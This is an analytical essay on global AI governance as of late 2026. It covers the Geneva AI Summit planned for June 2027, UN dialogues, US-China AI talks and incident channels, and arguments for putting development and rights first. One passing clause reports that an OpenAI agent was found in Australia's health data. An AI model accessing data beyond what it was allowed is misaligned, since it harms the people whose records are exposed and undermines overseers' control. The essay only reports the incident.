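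### Geneva as a meeting place and the summit of June 2027

Supporters of open forums often favour Geneva. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti called it "the natural home for this work", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. He pointed to the international organisations, scientific institutions, humanitarian agencies and diplomatic missions already in the city. An official can visit the bodies there that deal with AI's effects on telecommunications, labour law, patents and the laws of war in an afternoon.

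That is convenient, though it matters less for frontier risk than for most other AI questions. Geneva has no public institute with the standing of Britain's AI Security Institute in testing frontier models. The city appeals to rivals mainly because neither side controls it. One contributor to the Swiss consultations argued that Switzerland should actively engage China, because neutral convening is credible only if it engages both the US and China.

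The Geneva AI Summit, at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027, will test some of these claims. It will be held about seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue in New York and back to back with the ITU's AI for Good summit. The Swiss Federal Council announced in 2025 that the federal departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs would organise it jointly. The government has since appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit and recruit important participants. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs.

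The summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", combines its two priorities of prosperity through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will let governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss specific themes, according to BAKOM, the federal communications office.

Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials also want to establish stable and effective processes for global talks on AI governance. This may be their most useful aim, because each summit so far has had a different host with different interests, and nobody has had a standing duty to check whether the previous summit's promises were kept. Unlike the Global Dialogue, the summits have no UN resolution that gives every state a seat, so their openness depends on the host, which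 in 2028 will be the United Arab Emirates.

The Swiss government has listened to outsiders fairly early. In April 2026 two Swiss organisations gathered the views of 42 people at a roundtable, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate, and received 52 substantive written submissions. The results, in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), show little appetite for another declaration. Contributors wanted things that people could use after the summit, such as audit templates, training materials and pilot projects. The organisers distilled five priority areas:

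- trusted infrastructure, including open models
- practical tools for governance
- AI literacy and adoption
- human rights and humanitarian implications
- access and capacity-building for smaller states

Frontier risk is not among the contributors' priorities, though some proposed incident-reporting formats, evaluation benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Most of the contributors worked in Swiss business, research or government, so their priorities may reflect what the hosts hear most often but are a poor guide to what the world's governments want.

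A more international workshop in May reached similar conclusions. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), more than 65 participants from five regions put human rights first and asked the Swiss to prioritize present harms, such as biometric surveillance, alongside longer-term frontier risks. They also asked for travel funding and visa help, and proposed a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a deadline. Such a register would suit frontier safety well, because a developer's promise to test a model before release is easy to check against the release date.

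### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and back?

The summit series began with a focus on frontier risk. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England called for shared scientific evaluation of frontier systems, transparent testing and internationally coordinated research. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made safety commitments. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit", and one of its themes was fair access to computing infrastructure. New Delhi's "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026 emphasised wider access to AI resources and AI in many languages. It also drew in organisations from developing countries more than earlier summits had, according to the Global Network Initiative.

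As the summits became more inclusive, they paid less attention to frontier risk, which is a problem for the case for handling it in open forums. Wider participation is not the only possible explanation, since hosts shape the agenda and both France and India wanted to build up their own AI industries. But the pattern fits the UN's consultations, in which governments ranked capacity-building above safety.

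The plans for Geneva only partly reverse the trend. Safe use is one of two headline priorities, which gives it a firmer place than it had in New Delhi. But the Swiss announcements of July and August 2026 put prosperity first and do not single out frontier systems. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* welcomes the summit as a chance to move away from polarised debates about "doom or blind acceleration", which is no improvement for someone who thinks the risk of doom is substantial.

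The agenda could still change. The Swiss hosts wrote it before September 2026, when AI executives called for a slowdown and Australia disclosed its breach, and they deliberately left room for new developments. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate that month, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The hosts could easily justify adding loss of control to the programme.

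### Can 193 states move fast enough?

The main objection to forums open to every country is that a body of 193 states is slow and tends to settle on positions no state objects to. Isabella Wilkinson raised part of this objection in Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), before either new UN body had met. She noted that the UN's mechanisms cannot enforce anything and might not keep pace with the technology. She also doubted that such institutions could respond to a sudden AI crisis involving nuclear or biological security.

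The worry is that AI will advance faster than diplomats can draft agreements. Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap would take 24 months. At the doubling rate that the Scientific Panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 in that time. A testing framework that named particular dangerous tasks would be out of date by the time it was finished, but one that set out how to choose the tests and who updates them might remain useful.

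Supporters reply that the UN can coordinate the bodies that make the rules without having to make them itself. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from the July session for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers would do the detailed work. One coalition might agree on a common format for incident reports, for example, which other countries could then choose to adopt through the UN. No country could veto the format, because it would not need approval from all 193 UN members.

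This is a good answer to the objection that these forums are slow, at least for technical matters. It also fits Costa Rica's plan for minimal interoperability by 2027. Chatham House compares the idea to the UN's climate science panel, its aviation agency and the World Health Organization. That comparison is too generous, because the aviation agency does a good deal more than coordinate. It adopts safety standards, and a country that departs from one is supposed to notify the others.

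Camelli and de Mooij make a similar argument in the last annex of their roadmap. The UN would map the existing bodies and work out which is best placed to lead on each subject, leaving the G20, UNESCO and the standards organisations to continue their work. Governments could then choose between a council, a coordination mechanism among agencies, or an observatory. Camelli and de Mooij expect some resistance from countries that have invested in other forums, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process.

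Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, argued that networks on AI policy and safety were already producing unprecedented cooperation and that agility was their strength. He wanted the UN to concentrate on access and capacity-building instead of placing a coordinating structure above them. His advice is sensible where speed matters, but it leaves out the countries that do not belong to the networks. In an earlier report, the UN counted 118 countries outside the international AI governance initiatives it examined.

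Technical standards may offer a middle way. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that at the Geneva meetings, Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU called them the most practical entry point for cooperation. Companies often follow standards even when the law doesn't require it, because compliance helps them enter markets and raise money. If a hundred governments asked for the same test results before buying a model for public services, developers would have a commercial reason to supply them, though a company that made its money elsewhere could still refuse.

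Coordination has the least effect on the countries that matter most for frontier risk. Chatham House concedes that a Dialogue of Dialogues cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and expects it to help mainly countries outside their rivalry. The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial briefing there on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". He might tolerate a UN that only coordinates, but an official with that worry could easily see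 a shared safety baseline as the start of that drift.

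## The case for leaving frontier risk to the United States and China

American officials who distrust the UN on AI have still been willing to talk to China about it. The argument for leaving frontier risk to these two governments is that they have nearly everything a frontier developer needs. Brookings, citing the Scientific Panel, reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A limit on some dangerous kind of model would therefore cover most of the frontier if both governments accepted it, but very little if they refused and the other 191 UN members accepted it.

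Officials can also discuss secrets in a small closed meeting. If an American model found a flaw in software that runs power stations in the United States and China, US officials could not describe it to 193 delegations without alerting the people most likely to exploit it. They might hesitate to tell Beijing too, but a private channel would at least give them the choice.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says that national governments already struggle to keep up with AI and suspects that international organisations would struggle more. He expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront because these two countries have the most to gain and the most to lose. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials also see the talks as a way for Washington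 to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Americans could learn about these even from talks that produced no agreement, though the Chinese would be studying them just as closely.

People who favour this route disagree about how much it could achieve. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of frontier development. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side of the first official talks, thinks a grand treaty to slow AI is unlikely and would instead look for a few narrow national security risks that both countries want to reduce.

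### The 2024 Geneva talks

The two governments first held such talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months earlier, at Woodside near San Francisco, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about an emergency line for AI, so the idea behind the incident channel of 2026 goes back at least to that meeting.

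Neither country went to Geneva to strike a deal. Manoj Harjani wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that both set low expectations and did not anticipate a tangible outcome. The White House announced only an exchange of views on how each government understood and sought to address the risks of advanced AI. According to The Washington Post, a senior US official told reporters before the talks that the Americans were interested in how each side defined risk and safety.

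The Japan Times (2024) reports that about nine officials sat on each side. Center, then the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation with Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a more varied group from the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. An analyst at Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, inferred from the line-up that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, and AI safety as secondary. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that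 the Americans had brought technical experts. The analyst's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Chinese team also included officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator.

Each government published its own account. The American one, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), called the discussion "candid and constructive". The Americans stressed that people would enjoy AI's benefits only if it was safe, secure and trustworthy, and they wanted to keep lines of communication open. They also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China.

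The Chinese foreign ministry described the tone just as politely. In its account, which Geopolitechs published in translation, Chinese officials called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and protested sternly against US "restrictions and pressure". The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that they would carry out what their presidents had decided near San Francisco.

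China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any. Neither government's account gave a date for a second meeting. The next official AI dialogue came more than two years later, under a different US president.

### Why the talks stalled

Center gave his own explanation in a September 2026 NPR interview, which WVIA carried as *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said that the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously and that the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found his counterparts professional and courteous, but thought they chose not to take the risks of AI seriously and fell back on their standard diplomatic approach.

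Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

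Center has an obvious interest in blaming the other delegation, and no Chinese participant has given a comparably frank public account. To a Chinese official, export controls were part of the same subject, because the US government was asking China to worry about advanced AI while trying to stop China from building it. The Americans had also brought a grievance, about Chinese misuse of AI.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, spreads the blame more evenly. In his Brookings conversation with Edelman, he called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" because diplomats had not prepared it properly and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Hass's explanation is more useful to anyone planning another round, since an agenda is easier to fix than a rival's motives. But the two explanations could both be true. If China's main aim was to loosen the chip controls, better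 preparation would have exposed the disagreement earlier without resolving it.

By 2026 Center saw some grounds for hope, because more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously and China's leaders spoke about them a little more openly. China also had several capable models, which he thought gave it confidence. Yet he warned that Beijing might treat American anxiety about AI as an opportunity to sell its models around the world while Americans argued among themselves.

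### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could work together on AI.

The Geneva talks may have helped, but the evidence is thin. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the meeting. The Japan Times nevertheless reported that officials from both countries stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, adds that the two sides launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. (Jay Kimmel is a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety.)

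The United States committed in 2022 to keeping its nuclear weapons under human control, and RSIS notes that a State Department official urged China to do the same in May 2024, before the Geneva talks. The talks probably gave the Americans another chance to press that request.

The promise is also narrow. It would still allow an army to use AI to interpret radar data and advise a president that missiles were on their way, as long as the president decided whether to fire. If the system was wrong and the president had six minutes to decide, human control might offer little protection. The statement does not cover the development of frontier models, so it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit them.

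### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and found little interest. The mood changed abruptly in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic kept its new model Mythos from the public because hackers could have exploited it. In a Los Angeles Times article published days before Trump's visit to Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

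Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. During the visit they agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere.

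The details took another four months. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, where the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts this meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. So the AI talks have developed within the trade talks, under the same two negotiators.

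Xi then travelled to Washington for a state visit, which ended on 25 September. The two governments announced the channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Xi spoke of always keeping AI under human control.

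The United States and China use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and announced that both leaders had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt that wording. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the American name leaves it unclear whether the talks will cover the models of 2026 or something more powerful.

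The two governments also left the incident channel vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the plausible example of an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

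Still, the planned topics are much closer to frontier risk than anything in the Global Dialogue's summary. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Bessent named these topics within months of the agreement to talk, which is good evidence for the bilateral view.

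Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be near the limit of what the US-China relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

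### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not.

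No text shows which version the presidents meant. VOA reports that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement. In the official Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's description, but it is much more general and does not mention the military.

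On the same day, the presidents did issue a written declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that nobody can win a nuclear war and that the three countries would discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An unwritten understanding on AI may still influence how both governments behave, but it gives Chinese generals no text to follow and the next US president no text to inherit.

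On 20 November Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would restrict or when negotiations would happen, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China win the race, so this was a notable change of tone, though it is too early to say that his policy has changed.

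The next exchange was due by November. Officials set it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from the week before. The report gives no venue, and it is unclear whether or where the two sides met that day.

At the official US-China meetings described here for 2026, the leaders and their negotiators met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen, but never in Geneva. The two governments evidently do not need a neutral city to talk about AI, which weakens one of the arguments Swiss officials make for Geneva.

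### American objections to international regulation

The Trump administration wants to talk to China about AI but does not want international rules. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI but rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

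At the Global Dialogue in July, the American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. According to Brookings, she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. At the APEC summit in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle the technology. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch.

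The best argument for this position is that an international limit could end the American lead. Bessent says keeping that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. If the United States obeyed a limit and China quietly ignored it, China would end up with the most powerful systems, and the American attempt at regulation would have made the world less safe.

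They also have reason to think that a UN forum would favour China. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, where a large Chinese delegation promoted free Chinese models to ministers from Asia, Africa and elsewhere. Chinese companies had earlier helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, and Beijing had led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. An American official could conclude that more UN rules would mean more Chinese influence. However, the Trump administration's prominent AI officials did not attend the summit. Their absence left China's case largely unanswered and makes it more likely that a UN forum will favour China.

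The United States does accept some multilateral cooperation. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Brookings. But it resists a body that might tell American companies what they can build.

The argument about the American lead is strong against a limit that binds only the United States, but much weaker against one that binds both countries and that each can check. Trump's joint guardrails would have to be something like the second kind to restrict anyone. His position is therefore more consistent than it looks, because he can refuse to answer to 193 governments and still bargain with China, whose AI companies worry him.

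### Unofficial talks and their appearance in Geneva

Geneva still brings American and Chinese experts together. Shortly before the Global Dialogue opened, Edelman shared a stage there with Xiao Qian, his Chinese counterpart, at a conference on AI, security and ethics hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute. They described the unofficial (track 2) dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

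Edelman says the participants meet out of mutual interest, since their governments do not trust each other. They look for places where the two countries' policies could overlap, and either government can deny any connection with the result. Edelman, who has worked in government, points out that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of a single issue. Outside experts have that time and can give officials whatever seems useful.

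The experts have found shared worries about non-state actors using AI, especially for hacking and biological weapons. But Edelman doubted that Trump and Xi could easily discuss something as sensitive as bioterrorism. He was struck that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving faster than their government can follow. Hass recalls meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden jumps in productivity, and he advises judging the official dialogue with the same patience.

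It is hard to say how much the unofficial talks have influenced the official ones. The topics Bessent listed in September closely resemble the experts' worries, perhaps because officials had been listening, but by then Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had made the same dangers widely known.

### Other countries, two leaders and the chip controls

Leaving frontier risk to two governments would subject everyone else to their decisions. In June 2026 the United States imposed sudden export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which badly disrupted companies and governments abroad that used the company's models, according to Semafor. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could have similar effects, and neither would have to consult anyone else first. The incident channel would also exclude other governments, because it would carry warnings only between the two capitals.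 A government like Australia's, which found an OpenAI agent in its health data, would have to rely on someone else to pass those warnings on.

The two governments also cannot contain the risk alone if the models spread. Bessent wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, but Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that the world should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. Once a company has released an open-weight model, neither government can recall the copies. A bilateral limit would therefore have to cover the models that Chinese companies release for free as well as those that American companies build, and free models are central to China's appeal in developing countries.

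China does not publicly accept that the two countries should settle these matters alone. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel and described the talks with Washington as an important pathway alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also building the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the summer. China gives up little by supporting the UN, since the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone, but it still rejects an exclusive arrangement with the United States.

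The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That assurance is of limited use in planning for 2030. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which the economist Guo Shan told CNA left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. The 2024 talks lapsed when the US presidency changed hands. Edelman is more hopeful because Biden and Trump, who agreed on very little, both decided that they had to talk to China about AI.

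Even with the same leaders in office, an unrelated dispute can end a dialogue, and Kimmel lists several examples. China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A year later, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An incident channel for AI could fail in the same way when the two governments most needed it.

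Chip controls are the dispute most likely to interfere with cooperation between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent would probably agree, but Beijing has less reason to accept that arrangement if it expects to stay behind.

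The dispute over chips has not stopped the talks so far. Chips did not appear in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of the meeting, so the leaders seem to have kept them separate from the AI dialogue, which the 2024 delegations could not do. This may be difficult to maintain, because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, where chips are an obvious bargaining point, and the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

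## The case for putting development and rights first

An AI deal between the United States and China would do little for a health ministry that cannot tell whether the diagnostic software it bought works on its own patients. Most governments have roughly the same problem with the AI they import. Their citizens already face scammers who clone a relative's voice, police facial recognition, and abusers who use AI to make sexual images of children.

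People can accept that frontier risk is real and still want development and rights to come first. They can argue that a government should put its diplomatic effort where it can change something. A small state cannot slow OpenAI down, but it can train regulators, set conditions for what its ministries buy, or outlaw a kind of surveillance. These measures would also address harms that are happening now, while experts still disagree about how close a loss of control is. On this view, asking more than 190 governments to spend their two days a year on models from two countries is the wrong priority.

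### What the written submissions can show

The UN's consultation before the July session seems to support this view. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN received 1,532 written submissions by the end of April 2026, but the press release that announced the ranking, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), gives no counts and does not explain how the ranking was produced.

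On the consultation form, as reproduced by the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, respondents were to choose up to four of the General Assembly's seven topics, in no particular order. "First" therefore probably means that more governments ticked capacity-building than any other topic. The UN could truthfully have announced the same result if 80 out of 100 governments had ticked capacity-building and 78 had ticked safety.

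On the form, respondents also chose topics as priorities for "active engagement by your entity", so organisations may have ticked whatever they work on. The OECD, for example, explained its choice by what it could contribute. A respondent who ticked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" might have been worried about rogue agents or about a faulty loan-scoring tool. The ranking is therefore good evidence that governments want help with capacity, but weak evidence that they would rank frontier risk low.

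The disagreement over whether to put safety or development first also doesn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative. Many of the people who put safety first probably live in developing countries whose governments did not. Researchers could check this in the submissions, which the UN has published.

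### Developing countries and the money

The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation that supports developing countries in negotiations, says AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, used almost the same words in Geneva. It wants the Dialogue to be judged by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

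The case is mostly economic. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains that developing countries cannot outbid rich ones for advanced chips, so they rely on what outside partners volunteer. That help can leave them dependent on a foreign supplier without closing the gap with rich countries. Companies also train models on data from developing countries, whose people see little or none of the benefit. About 1.2 billion people in these countries will reach working age over the next decade, so their finance ministers may reasonably worry more about AI's effect on jobs than about the risks of models that have not been released.

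The proposed remedies are small relative to the problem. António Guterres suggested a $3 billion global fund, according to The Tribune's *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires*. Split equally among 130 countries, it would give each about $23 million. The Group of 77 asks only for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would leave its members dependent on donors, as the South Centre fears. The South Centre wants governments to make technology transfer mandatory, but the Global Dialogue has no power to require it.

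Voluntary funding has been slow to appear, even for small expenses. For the July session, the United Nations lists four contributors to support for participants from developing countries: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

Leaders in these countries also have less reason to campaign on AI's dangers, because many of their citizens like the technology. In a survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, the researchers reported in the South African outlet Stuff. The survey leaves out older workers, who may have more to lose. But governments from the Global South were also much more positive about AI's benefits in their speeches at the UN in September 2026, even as warnings of existential risk grew, according to a brief listed on the South Centre's *AI Governance*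 page.

### Lawyers and campaigners on accountability

Human rights advocates also want attention to present harms, but they are much less sure that more AI is the answer. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, three legal scholars reviewed the governments' statements from Geneva. They found that the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan never mentioned human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did.

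Uruguay's delegation had also delivered the Group of 77's statement. The omission therefore reflects what a very large bloc can agree on more than what each member thinks. Japan is also on the list, which is another reason not to treat this as a failing of poor countries.

The three scholars singled out universal access to AI, and governments' ability to set conditions on that access, as the theme that could produce commitments. They did not call for a rights treaty. They also noted that the statements contained very little about where governments should meet to keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

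In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions urge governments to treat AI as a fundamental human rights issue rather than solely a developmental one. They want liability law that can trace a harm to a particular design choice, public information about how companies manage risk, and a clear division of responsibility along the supply chain. If a welfare office wrongly cuts off a family's benefits because of a model that one company trained, another adapted and a third installed, the family may not know whom to sue, and each company can blame the other two.

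A focus on development can also leave out rights. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which called for "industry-led voluntary measures" without attaching rights standards to them, according to Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*. A keyword count found that "innovation" and "growth" appeared often in the summit's programme, but "human rights" and "surveillance" hardly appeared in the titles of its main sessions.

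Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab think the Global Dialogue has the same weakness. Writing for the Global Network Initiative, they criticise its "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more access to AI is always good. They would first ask which companies and investors profit when a risky technology spreads, and whether the technology helps development projects at all. This is a fair challenge to the South Centre as well as to the UN, since a fund for computing power could mostly pay foreign chipmakers and cloud providers.

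They complain that the July session seldom placed responsibility on frontier companies or on governments that promote AI despite its harms. The programme partly supports this complaint. No frontier developer joined the safety discussion, and the head of Google Research spoke in the discussion on AI's opportunities, where he stressed cultural differences between users, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

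Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier companies. Anyone who proposes this has to explain what happens when a company stays away or refuses. The Institute for Human Rights and Business puts this question directly to the UN in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Part of Aneja and Gupta's answer is to equip regulators and campaigners with tools such as procurement standards and incident-reporting systems. A ministry does not need the UN's permission to refuse to buy a model whose developer will not disclose its test results. One small customer will not change a company's behaviour, but several countries in a region might if they bought together.

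The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, used its submission to the United Nations to call on governments to adopt a broader principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this idea from climate law, every country has duties, but those that did most to cause the problem have more of them. Applied to frontier risk, it would put the heaviest burden on the United States and China. China has always counted as a developing country in the climate talks, so its diplomats might be less willing to support the principle if it put China among the countries with the most duties.

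### China's offer

China wants to be seen as helping developing countries with AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue closed. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

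Pakistan and Indonesia were among the founders, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Both had just complained at the Global Dialogue about rules or tests they lacked the capacity to meet or check, so a partner that offered help without lecturing would understandably appeal to them.

Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), bringing the organisation's total to at least 36 signatories.

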